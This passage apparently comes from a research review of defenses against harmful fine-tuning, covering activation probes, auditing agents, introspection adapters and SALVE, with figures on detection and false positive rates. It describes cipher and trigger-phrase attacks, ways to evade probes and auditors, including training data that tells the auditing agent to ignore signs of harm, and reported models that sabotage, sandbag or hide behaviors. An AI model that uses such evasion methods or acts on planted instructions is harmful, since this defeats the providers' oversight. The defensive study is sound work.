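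Better training and probe design can reduce false positives caused by alarming words. He et al. average the probe's scores over short windows of text and then average the eight highest windows, so one suspicious phrase is not enough to trigger a flag. Suppose a harmless chemistry conversation has eight windows, one scoring 6 and the rest −2. A probe that used only the highest score would report a 99.8% probability of harm. The average of the eight is −1, which gives a probability of 27%. A harmful exchange that scores 3 in every window would still get 95%. With this method and a related change to training, their probe caught about a third more harmful exchanges than a strong earlier design at a false positive rate of 1%. It still had difficulty with long technical conversations between experts.

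Another option is to follow the user's message with an instruction that describes the classification task, and then read the activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites evidence that this improves monitoring on unfamiliar data. It takes little extra compute because the model can reuse its earlier computation.

### Limits of monitoring during use

In the CIFR experiments, the probe judged requests to a model that the customer already had, whereas an auditing agent examines a fine-tuning job before release. If the probe misses a request, the attacker gets the answer, and the provider may never find out. But by waiting, the provider avoids having to guess the code, because the attacker has to use it. The probe also needs the text only while the model processes it, so it could work for customers whose data the provider has agreed not to store.

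A provider could also try running the probe before release by feeding the customer's own training examples through the fine-tuned model and looking for high scores. This would be a simple form of attack-specific elicitation. The CIFR paper mentions using thresholds to reject whole datasets, but its experiments score only prompts.

The paper's biggest limitation is that it did not test an adaptive attacker. The researchers designed the attacks to evade text filters, and then tested a probe against them. A real attacker who knew that providers use probes could try to choose training data that misleads them, even without seeing the probe's weights. The study by He and colleagues did not test such an attacker either. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the modestly encouraging result that a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless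 prompts after developers had trained a model against an earlier probe. However, those developers were trying to make the model safer, and an attacker would have the opposite aim.

CIFR also covers only seven encodings and one original model. Its researchers did not test the attacks that Davies and colleagues built from individually harmless items. The CIFR researchers acknowledge both gaps and recommend using CIFR alongside other safety tests.

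### Probes in production

Since the CIFR paper appeared, Anthropic and Google have both built probes for their commercial models. These probes guard against misuse through prompts, not fine-tuning, but they show how activation monitoring works at scale and what it takes to keep false positives low.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and makes the final decision from a weighted combination of the two scores. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

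In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which measures what a system would do without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be below 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have blocked over a hundred times as many requests. This is a strong argument for the two-threshold approach in the CIFR paper, or something like it.

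People trying to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. The probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe performed best when it used every layer of the model, whereas CIFR's probe uses only one.

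Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that the probes had the most difficulty with very long prompts. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a short harmful request barely changes the result. With invented numbers, if 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 899,900 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is still almost exactly −1. Using the highest token score instead avoids this problem but creates many chances for a false alarm. The researchers settled on a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

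| How the probe combines scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest token scores (one version) | 0% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |

CIFR's probe uses only the last token, and the benchmark doesn't test long prompts, so its scores may not hold for customers who send whole documents or codebases.

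Google's system also uses two thresholds, with the probe deciding the clear cases and a language model judging those in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide. The selected probe alone flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.71% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes against cyber misuse and accepted that they would cause some friction for legitimate security work. A provider that monitors fine-tuned models would face a similar problem with customers in medicine, chemistry or content moderation.

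Adaptive attacks are still a problem for these systems. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, even though the attackers could change only the prompt. An attacker with fine-tuning access can also change the model.

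## Auditing agents that examine a job before release

An auditing agent, unlike a probe, does its work before the customer can use the fine-tuned model. The agent is a language model that reads some of the job's data, forms a hypothesis about how the job might be harmful, tests it on the fine-tuned model and writes a report with a risk score.

Developers first used such agents to look for hidden flaws in their own models. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that uncovered seven of ten behaviors that researchers had implanted in test models. Every test model had an implanted behavior, but most fine-tuning customers are innocent, so an agent that audits their jobs must avoid false positives as well as missed attacks. In October 2025, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini adapted the idea to customers' jobs in *Detecting Adversarial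 Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*.

### Tools and risk scores

The auditing agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with written instructions but no extra training. It can use six tools in any order, any number of times.

| Tool | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Read the data | The number of examples, and one example per request |
| Summarize the data | A smaller model's notes on each block of 100 examples, plus an overall summary |
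| Query the models | Answers from the original and fine-tuned models to the same question |
| Run a benchmark | The share of harmful answers to a standard set of 330 harmful requests |
| Adapt the benchmark | The same measurement after the agent changes the instructions, rewrites the requests or decodes the answers |
| Run code | The output of a Python program, mostly used to encode and decode text |

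The summaries are useful because the agent reads only a small part of a large file. If 10 of 1,000 examples carry the attack and the agent reads 20 at random, it has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 10. The summarizing model reads every example and passes suspicious ones to the agent word for word. With the summaries, the agent detected an attack of this kind that it had mostly missed without them.

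After its investigation, the agent scores the job from 0 to 10. Its instructions define 0–2 as minimal risk and 9–10 as critical risk, meaning severe and systematic safety failures. The provider sets a threshold and treats any job that scores at or above it as an attack. The instructions do not describe particular attacks, because the researchers wanted the agent to detect new ones too.

### The thirteen test jobs

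Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier research and five legitimate jobs. They trained all thirteen models through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

Two of the attacks are encrypted. Walnut53 uses a visible cipher, and EndSpeak hides its content in ordinary-looking verse. Two others train the model to stop refusing requests when it receives a special instruction, and a fifth mixes one of these attacks into a mostly harmless dataset. The sixth trains the model on insecure computer code, which can cause misbehavior well beyond programming, and the seventh uses similar training with a trigger phrase. The eighth trains the model on lists of numbers written by a badly behaved model, which can pass on that model's traits (subliminal learning).

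The legitimate jobs include fine-tuning on two general chat datasets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), protein data, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code for teaching security. The last three are deliberately difficult because they look unusual or contain material that could alarm a reviewer.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. It flagged some examples in the two datasets that included HelpSteer, but it also flags 10.75% of HelpSteer on its own. In the dataset with the buried attack, it flagged only benign examples.

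### Attack-specific elicitation

For attack-specific elicitation on a cipher job, the agent reads several training examples, works out the cipher and uses it to write a harmful test request. It then sends the request to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model usually cannot understand it. If the fine-tuned model replies in the cipher, the agent decodes the reply and checks whether it is harmful. For other attacks, the agent includes in its test request the trigger phrase or special instruction it found in the data.

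The agent can also convert the whole benchmark this way, so that its conclusion rests on many requests instead of one or two. The next table shows what it measured in one published audit of each job. A dash means the published report gives no figure.

| Job | Harmful answers, ordinary test | Harmful answers, attack-specific test | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: special instruction, first version | 10.0% | 84.0% | 9 |
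| Attack: special instruction, second version | 0.7% | 31.3% | 9 |
| Attack: buried in harmless data | 2.3% | 51.0% | 9 |
| Attack: insecure code with trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% | 9 |
| Attack: Walnut53 cipher | – | 48.7% | 9 |
| Attack: EndSpeak hidden text | 14.3% | 34.7% | 9 |
| Attack: insecure code | 11.0% | – | 8 |
| Attack: subliminal learning | 4.3% | – | 6 |
| Legitimate: Alpaca | 7.3% | – | 2 |
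| Legitimate: HelpSteer | 2.3% | – | 3 |
| Legitimate: protein data | 7.3% | – | 6 |
| Legitimate: Kashmiri | 7.0% | – | 4 |
| Legitimate: teaching security | 1.7% | – | 6 |

In the ordinary test, the Alpaca and protein models look worse than four of the attack models. No pass mark could separate the two groups, because a mark strict enough to reject the model with the trigger phrase would also reject the protein model. Harm rates are much higher in the attack-specific test, between 31% and 84%.

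Some unusual inputs can make even the original model misbehave, so a high rate of harmful answers under such inputs does not prove that fine-tuning caused the harm. Testing the original model on the same inputs provides a control. In the audit of the buried attack, the original model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of requests under the special instruction, compared with 51.0% for the fine-tuned model. In the audit of the first special-instruction attack, the original model's rate was zero.

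At a threshold of 9, the agent would flag six of these eight attacks and none of the legitimate jobs. Lowering the threshold to 6 would catch all eight attacks but also flag the protein and security-teaching customers. The researchers chose which reports to publish as examples, and the agent did less well across all its audits.

### Results by tool set

With each set of tools, the researchers audited each model 20 times, which made 160 audits of attacks and 100 of legitimate jobs. They report running over 1,400 audits in total. The table gives the AUROC and the detection rate at three false positive rates.

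| Tools | At 0% | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Querying only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Reading only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Reading, querying, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Reading, querying, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
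| Reading, querying, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Reading, querying, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 56.2%, achieved with the fullest set of tools, though the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 50%. An agent that could only query the models did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.563, because without the fine-tuning data it had no basis for choosing its queries. Reading that data was the most useful single tool.

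The agent with the most tools had a lower AUROC than the agent that only read the data. The extra tools made the agent more certain about attacks, but they also helped it find weaknesses in legitimate models and raised some of those models' scores.

The 56.2% figure is also fragile. It uses a threshold of 9, which 90 of the 160 attack audits and one of the 100 legitimate audits reached. If one more legitimate audit had scored 9, the provider would have needed a threshold of 10 to stay within a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate would then have been 6.2%, because only ten attack audits scored 10.

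The same sensitivity probably explains the jump from 4.2% to 56.2% when the agent could run code. The AUROC did not change, and the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate rose by less than a percentage point. A few legitimate audits with very high scores could account for most of the difference. The set with the adapted benchmark but no summaries or code looks like a safer choice, because it detected 45.3% of attacks with no false positives and had the highest AUROC.

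### Results on the two ciphers

At a threshold of 9, the agent with all its tools caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. It worked out the Walnut53 and EndSpeak encodings from the training examples and got harmful encoded answers from both models. The rates in the published audits, 48.7% for Walnut53 and 34.7% for EndSpeak, measure how often the models misbehaved, not how often the agent caught the attacks.

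EndSpeak was harder to detect than Walnut53. The agent made more mistakes when encoding and decoding EndSpeak because it had to keep track of order across a long passage, whereas Walnut53 requires only substitution.

Since Halawi and colleagues published their attack in 2024, models have gained the ability to learn a cipher from a few examples, according to Egler and colleagues. Further progress should help auditors, but it may also help attackers. The attacker also has an advantage because a fine-tuned model can learn a code from thousands of examples, while the agent has to learn it from the handful it reads during the audit.

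The attacks in the test may also have been easier to detect than real ones. Both cipher datasets state openly that the task involves a cipher, and all eight attacks build on published research that the auditor's underlying model may have seen in training. The researchers suspect this happened with the trigger-phrase attack, which received some of the highest average scores.

### Panels, other auditor models and cost

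Scores vary between audits of the same model, partly because an agent can fixate on one odd example. To reduce this variation, the researchers tried a panel of ten agents, each of which audited the job. A final agent received their conclusions, could read their full records and investigate further, and gave the only score that counted.

| Agent with reading and querying tools | At 0% | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
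|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Panel of ten and a final agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

With no false positives, the panel detected 49.4% of attacks, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. The gain is much smaller at a 5% false positive rate, which suggests the panel mainly removes stray high scores on legitimate jobs. Repeating an audit can correct an occasional error, but if the agent cannot decode a cipher at all, ten copies of it will probably fail in the same way.

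Detection also depends on the auditor model. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, gave legitimate jobs suitably low scores but could not get the attack models to reveal their harmful behavior. Sonnet 4 was best at drawing out this behavior but also gave more false alarms.

The researchers did not use Claude Opus 4, a larger model, because its safeguards made it refuse to engage with explicit cipher content or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A provider that wants to use its most capable model as an auditor may need a version with fewer safeguards.

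An audit with the two basic tools took about 24 turns and several minutes. It cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 cost of the average fine-tuning job in the study. The agent with these tools detected 20.3% of attacks. The researchers say that the benchmark and summaries add to the cost, but they give no figure for the agent that detected 56.2%. A panel would cost at least $10, or about 8% of the average job. The proportion is much higher for small jobs. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo that Stanford's HAI described cost less than $0.20 to train, so even the basic audit would cost at least five times as much.

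### How well the study measures false positives

The 1% false positive rate comes from one false positive in 100 audits. Even if the audits were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 0.03% to about 5.4%. The panel had no false positives, but if its record also covered 100 legitimate audits, the interval would still reach 3.6%.

The 100 audits are not independent, because they cover only five legitimate models, with 20 audits of each. If the agent flags something in the protein data in one audit, it will probably flag it in others. A standard correction divides the number of audits by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of audits per model and ρ is the correlation between audits of the same model. With m = 20 and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 100 audits carry about as much information as 21 independent ones.

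Five models are also too few to represent the variety of a provider's customers. Suppose that one legitimate job in ten belongs to a type that the agent almost always flags. A random sample of five jobs would contain none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the study would then miss a false positive rate of about 10%. Like CIFR, the test set also includes no honest customer who uses a private shorthand, which would make the job look much like a cipher attack.

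The researchers also chose the threshold and the best set of tools using the same audits they reported, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new jobs. But several of their legitimate jobs are harder than usual, so a provider whose customers mostly upload support conversations might see fewer false alarms.

A related weakness is that the detection rate averages eight attacks with equal weight, while a real attacker would prefer one that the agent usually misses. Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate, but an attacker is unlikely to choose it because it may require access to a badly behaved model of the same type.

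### What the rates mean for a provider

In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs with 10 attacks, an agent with a detection rate of 56.2% would catch about 6 attacks and miss 4. A false positive rate of 1% would again mean about 100 wrongful flags. The share of flags that are correct is

dr / [dr + f(1 − r)]

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and r is the share of jobs that are attacks. With these numbers, it is about 5%, or one flag in 19.

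| False positive rate | Legitimate jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 36% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 5.4% | 539 | 1% |

The table keeps the detection rate at 56.2%, though in practice a stricter threshold would lower both the detection rate and the false positive rate. The pattern holds whenever attacks are rare. Even perfect detection would find only the remaining 4 attacks, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would save 90 customers from being wrongly flagged.

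Reviewing about 106 jobs to find 6 attacks may be acceptable if each review takes an hour, especially since the agent explains its reasoning and includes its evidence. A reviewer can rerun the suspicious request on both models to check the result.

The provider also has to limit repeated attempts. If each submission has a 44% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can submit three jobs without consequences has an 82% chance of getting at least one through.

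### When a false positive is partly right

Some of the agent's high scores on legitimate jobs have a reasonable basis. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in that language, although its answers were mostly incoherent. The model trained on insecure code meant for teaching produced insecure code when users had not asked for it. The protein model answered questions about weaponization that the original model refused. The agent also flagged the protein model's confident and possibly false medical claims.

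In one audit of the Alpaca model, the agent wrote a harmful request in a simple, well-known code unrelated to the training data. The original model decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned model answered. Fine-tuning had really weakened the model's refusals, but the customer did nothing malicious. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can make even a legitimate model misbehave, which makes it difficult to cleanly separate attacks from legitimate jobs.

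A single risk score adds to the difficulty because it combines the danger of the model with the intent of the customer. A provider might want to hold back the protein model and help the customer repair it, but would not want to treat the customer as an attacker. Separate scores for danger and intent might work better. The agent already gathers evidence for each, since the model's answers show how dangerous the model is and the dataset may show whether someone designed it to cause harm. The study did not test separate scores.

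### How an attacker might evade the agent

The researchers expect attackers to try data that the agent cannot understand or data that distracts it. The first kind includes subtler forms of hidden text and triggers based on the meaning of a request instead of a fixed phrase. An attacker might also use training examples to address the agent directly, claiming that the dataset is harmless and instructing the agent to ignore any sign to the contrary. Language models that read untrusted text are generally vulnerable to this because they can mistake the text for instructions.

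The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they warn that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Their study therefore gives limited evidence about adaptive attackers, as does the CIFR study of probes. However, the provider can change the agent's instructions, tools and underlying model without telling customers, so an attacker cannot be sure how the agent will examine a job.

### Newer agents and tools

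Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, and newer models may be better auditors. The clearest later test of an auditing agent was on a developer's own models and involved no ciphers. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work without trying to hide it. They mixed these with two benign versions and ran a blind audit with the agent that Anthropic uses before releasing its models.

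The agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's summary reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, but the evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of transcripts. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misbehavior and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, hardly different from a harmless model's. The human researcher caught the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

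An encrypted attack may show up in only a few of an auditing agent's tests, so the agent could easily give the fine-tuning job a low overall risk score. In the panel that Egler and colleagues tested, the final agent could read the full records of the earlier audits, which should help. A provider could also send the most alarming test results to a human reviewer even if the overall score is low.

The agent's success also depends on the baseline. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the agent would have succeeded without human help if they had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less than either benign test version. A provider that audits customers' jobs has a noisier baseline, because harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals.

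In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), stronger models that only read the training data reliably flagged both special-instruction attacks from the 2025 study but had difficulty with a newer attack made entirely of harmless examples.

Egler and colleagues expected agents to improve with longer investigations, multi-turn conversations and access to the model's internals, including probes. Researchers have since developed other tools that use the internals. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes a method that isolates the dominant change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, and they report that it can help detect encrypted attacks.

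## Recovering in words what a model was taught: introspection adapters and SALVE

An auditing agent has to guess what is wrong with a fine-tuned model before it can test the guess. Two methods from 2026 could supply the guess without anyone having to decipher the attacker's code, because both produce a readable description of what a model learned. Introspection adapters get this description from the fine-tuned model. SALVE, short for Search-Aided Latent Verbalization, works from the customer's dataset and searches for a written instruction that would have much the same effect as training on it.

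### Training an introspection adapter

A provider that asks a fine-tuned model about its unusual habits will usually get a stock answer about being helpful. To get accurate answers, Shenoy and colleagues trained on examples whose correct answers they already knew. They fine-tuned many copies of one original model, Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments, giving each copy a known behavior. For instance, one copy plays down fire risks, and another introduces mistakes when asked to fix spelling. Their training set has 682 copies in eight categories.

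They then trained a single LoRA adapter to work on all the copies. Call the original model M, the change that fine-tuning made to copy i Δᵢ, and the introspection adapter A. Let x be a general question, such as whether the model behaves unusually on certain prompts, and let y be a correct description of that copy's behavior. The training minimizes

loss(A) = −log p(y | x), computed with M + Δᵢ + A and averaged over copies, questions and descriptions

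This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, except that M and Δᵢ stay fixed and only A changes.

The adapter cannot do well by memorizing a single answer, because all the copies share it and are asked much the same questions. Suppose 100 copies have 100 different behaviors. If the adapter ignored the differences between copies, it could do no better than give every description a probability of 1/100, for a loss of 4.6. To reach a lower loss, it has to make each copy's answer depend on Δᵢ, and therefore on what that copy learned. A provider can then attach the same adapter to a customer's model and ask the same questions.

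The adapter seems mostly to bring out information that the model already has. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by about 2.4. In a model trained to put a caution label on every sentence, words related to that habit appeared in the intermediate layers and then faded before the output, even without the adapter.

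After this first stage, the adapter often makes models report behaviors they don't have. The second stage tries to reduce these inventions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers held back a tenth of the behaviors from the first stage, applied the adapter to those copies and had a language model score each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. In each pair, the preferred report y⁺ scores at least 7 and the rejected report y⁻ scores at least two points less. Some pairs set the true description against a description of an unrelated behavior. In its standard form, the DPO loss for one pair is

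−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

r(y) is the increase in the log-probability of report y since the end of the first stage, β is a constant, and σ is the same formula a probe uses to turn a score into a probability. The loss falls as accurate reports become more likely relative to invented ones.

The second stage raised the rate of correct reports on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior. But the training has a gap for providers, because every copy has some implanted behavior and the adapter is never trained on a case where the right answer is that nothing unusual happened. The scoring guide also gives bland statements such as "I try to be helpful" a 3 or 4 out of 10, so they can only be the rejected half of a pair, even though they would be the correct answer for many honest customers' models.

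### The test on nine encrypted attacks

Shenoy and colleagues used the attack published by Halawi and colleagues to build nine models, each with a different cipher. The adapter had not been trained on encoded text or on models that had learned to stop refusing.

The researchers attached the adapter to each model and collected 100 self-reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grouped similar reports, discarded what looked like noise and listed the five behaviors it judged most likely to be real. A run counted as a success if any of the five matched the truth.

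With five runs per model, the procedure succeeded in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%). Seven of the nine models had at least one success, and their average success rate was 74%. The procedure failed in all ten runs on the other two. Success seems to depend more on the cipher than on luck, so a provider could not expect to catch every attack by repeating the procedure.

Single answers were much less reliable, with 7% to 28% correct, depending on the model. At 7%, the summarizing model has to pick out about 7 correct reports from 100. It can do this when the correct reports agree with one another and the false ones don't, but some false reports recur. In one published list that the grader marked as correct, the top prediction was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a false report this adapter often makes. The right answer, that the model complies uncritically with requests, came second. The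 grader had the right answer to compare against, but a provider reading the same list would not know which prediction to believe.

The reports mention the loss of refusals but never the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues were not surprised, because the names of the ciphers appeared only in users' messages and fine-tuning trained the models only on the answers. But the omission makes a correct report hard to confirm. A reviewer who reads that a model complies with anything would naturally try some harmful requests in plain English, see the model refuse them and perhaps dismiss the report as made up. Attack-specific elicitation would show whether the report is correct, but it requires the reviewer to look at the training data.

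The same report could also be true of an honest customer's model that lost some of its refusals by accident.

### AuditBench and the effect of model size

AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors of 14 kinds, such as flattery or covert loyalty to a country, and not to admit to them. In the standard test, an investigating agent questions a model using one or more added tools and makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Shenoy and colleagues ran this test 16 times on each model to compare tools.

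| Tool given to the agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | 59% |
| Next-best tool | 53% |
| Best earlier tool that reads the model's internals | 44% |

With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described themselves at least once, so the method can work on models whose training discouraged confession. Its lead over the next-best tool is modest, however, and three of the adapter's developers also helped build AuditBench. Every model in the set has a hidden behavior, so the test measures a detection rate but not a false positive rate.

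Adapters work better on larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. This is encouraging for providers because leading commercial models are probably much larger, but the test used only behaviors from the same categories as the training copies.

Unfamiliar kinds of behavior are harder to report correctly. On Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised correct reports on familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, correct reports rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then leveled off. A provider worried about encrypted attacks could add examples of them to the training copies. The researchers expect this approach to detect related behaviors very well, but they did not try it with ciphers.

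An adapter trained to answer both direct and open questions was over 90% accurate at confirming or denying that a model had a particular behavior. A provider could use such an adapter to check a suspicion from another source, for example that a model answers harmful requests in code. This experiment also did not include encrypted attacks.

### Invented reports

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false positive rate. When they applied it to models without any specially trained behavior, it tended to describe behaviors from its own training set. They do not give a false positive rate for legitimate jobs, so the 57.8% is not comparable with the auditing agent's detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%.

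In another experiment, the researchers attached the adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose, a behavior known as sandbagging. These models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that do not sandbag falsely made the same claim in 15.8% of theirs. The comparison is rough because the researchers had no benign version of the 70-billion-parameter model to use as a control.

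The only independent test so far is more discouraging. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied the published adapter for Qwen3-14B to seven models with hidden behaviors and one with none. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behavior. The hit rate averaged 39% and was below 10% for three of the eight models. Across all eight, 59% of the answers confidently described a behavior the model did not have.

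The adapter's successes were also hard to predict. Its hit rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers and zero for one that switches to French entirely. For the first behavior, changing only the LoRA settings used to train the model reduced the adapter's success from near-perfect to almost none. A provider could limit this problem by training its copies with the same settings as its customers' jobs. False reports would be harder to fix. When the adapter was tested on a model with no hidden behavior, trained on ordinary instructions with human-written answers, most of its wrong answers described quirks the model didn't have.

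These results may be worse than a provider would see, because adapters do better on larger models and Qwen3-14B is a fifth the size of the model in the encrypted-attack test. Kutsyk and Zieliński were also promoting a rival method, and they tested no encrypted attacks. Still, a provider that flagged every job that produced an alarming self-report would probably flag a large share of its honest customers.

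Training on more benign models might reduce the inventions, but it can also lower the rate of correct reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included the category of benign role-play, that rate fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6% on AuditBench's misaligned models. They suspect that training on so many helpful models makes the adapter less likely to report harm. Because nearly all customers of hosted fine-tuning are honest, a provider may have to accept some of this loss.

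### The adapter's costs and resistance to attackers

Most of the expense comes before the first audit, when the provider has to train hundreds of copies of the model, write descriptions for them and run both stages of adapter training. An adapter works only on models derived from one original model, so a provider that offers fine-tuning on five models would have to repeat the process for each. It can save some effort by training on fewer behaviors, since Shenoy and colleagues kept all of the AuditBench performance with 40% of the behaviors in each category. Once the adapter is trained, auditing a fine-tuning job takes only about 100 short answers and a few calls to a summarizing model. The researchers publish no dollar figures, but each audit should be cheap.

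Nobody has tested the adapter against an attacker who trains a model to defeat it. AuditBench comes closest, but it trained its models to resist ordinary questioning, not the adapter. As with an auditing agent, the provider can keep the adapter private, so the attacker cannot check whether an evasion works.

An attacker might instead give the model other odd behaviors to distract from the harmful one. One of the UK AI Security Institute's models had such distracting behaviors, and the adapter often reported them alongside the sandbagging or in place of it. The summary makes this worse because it keeps only five predictions.

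### A separate adapter for each job

Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, SAR, trains a small reporting adapter for each job. It first averages the model's activations on the customer's data and subtracts their average on ordinary prompts. The result is a direction in the activations that should represent what the data taught the model. SAR then trains the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the loss keeps the answers in coherent English, so that a model trained to write French describes this habit in English instead of answering in French.

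SAR's average hit rate on the eight models was 66%, and 29% of its answers were inventions. The improvement over the introspection adapter may be smaller than these figures suggest. Based on independent raters' labels for a sample of the answers, SAR cuts inventions by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, rather than 2.

One experiment suggests that SAR draws on the model and doesn't just paraphrase the dataset. The researchers applied it at five points during the training of the model that switches to French, with the same dataset throughout. The hit rate was at most 8% at the two points where the model had barely learned the behavior, and rose above 50% once the model had learned it.

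An encrypted attack would be a hard case for SAR. The attacker's data differs from ordinary prompts most obviously in being encrypted, so the direction might represent the encryption more than the harm.

### Subliminal learning and the idea behind SALVE

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. In the standard demonstration, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's numbers. The student becomes more likely to say that its favorite animal is the cat, even though the data never mentions cats.

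*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* cites both encrypted attacks and training on lists of numbers as cases where a dataset transmits a signal that is not visible in individual examples. A method that finds the signal in lists of numbers might therefore also find it in encoded text.

SALVE makes use of the fact that the teacher's trait came from a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the conversation. It searches for the system prompt s that minimizes

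L(s) = −log p(y | x, s), averaged over the dataset's pairs of question x and answer y

Fine-tuning minimizes the same quantity by changing the model's weights. SALVE leaves the weights of the original model alone and changes only the prompt.

In theory, the best possible answer is the prompt that generated the data, which we can call s*. With unlimited data, the average loss splits into two parts:

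L(s) = average entropy of p(· | x, s*) + average KL divergence from p(· | x, s*) to p(· | x, s)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are, and it doesn't depend on s. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities under s are from those under s*. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt can have a lower loss than s*.

For example, suppose the teacher answers every question with either 7 or 3, and under s* it answers 7 with probability 0.6. The average loss under s* is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4, or 0.673. This is the minimum, and another prompt reaches it only if it also gives 7 a probability of 0.6. A prompt that made 7 and 3 equally likely would have a loss of 0.693, and one that gave 7 a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.984.

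Hu and colleagues also show that under mild assumptions no other prompt ties with s*, because two different prompts almost never give a model exactly the same output probabilities. Real datasets depart from the theory because they are finite and researchers usually filter the teacher's answers. A customer's dataset may depart from it much further. If the appliance company's employees wrote its support answers, or an attacker collected harmful answers elsewhere, there is no generating prompt to recover, and SALVE can only look for an instruction that approximates the effect of the data.

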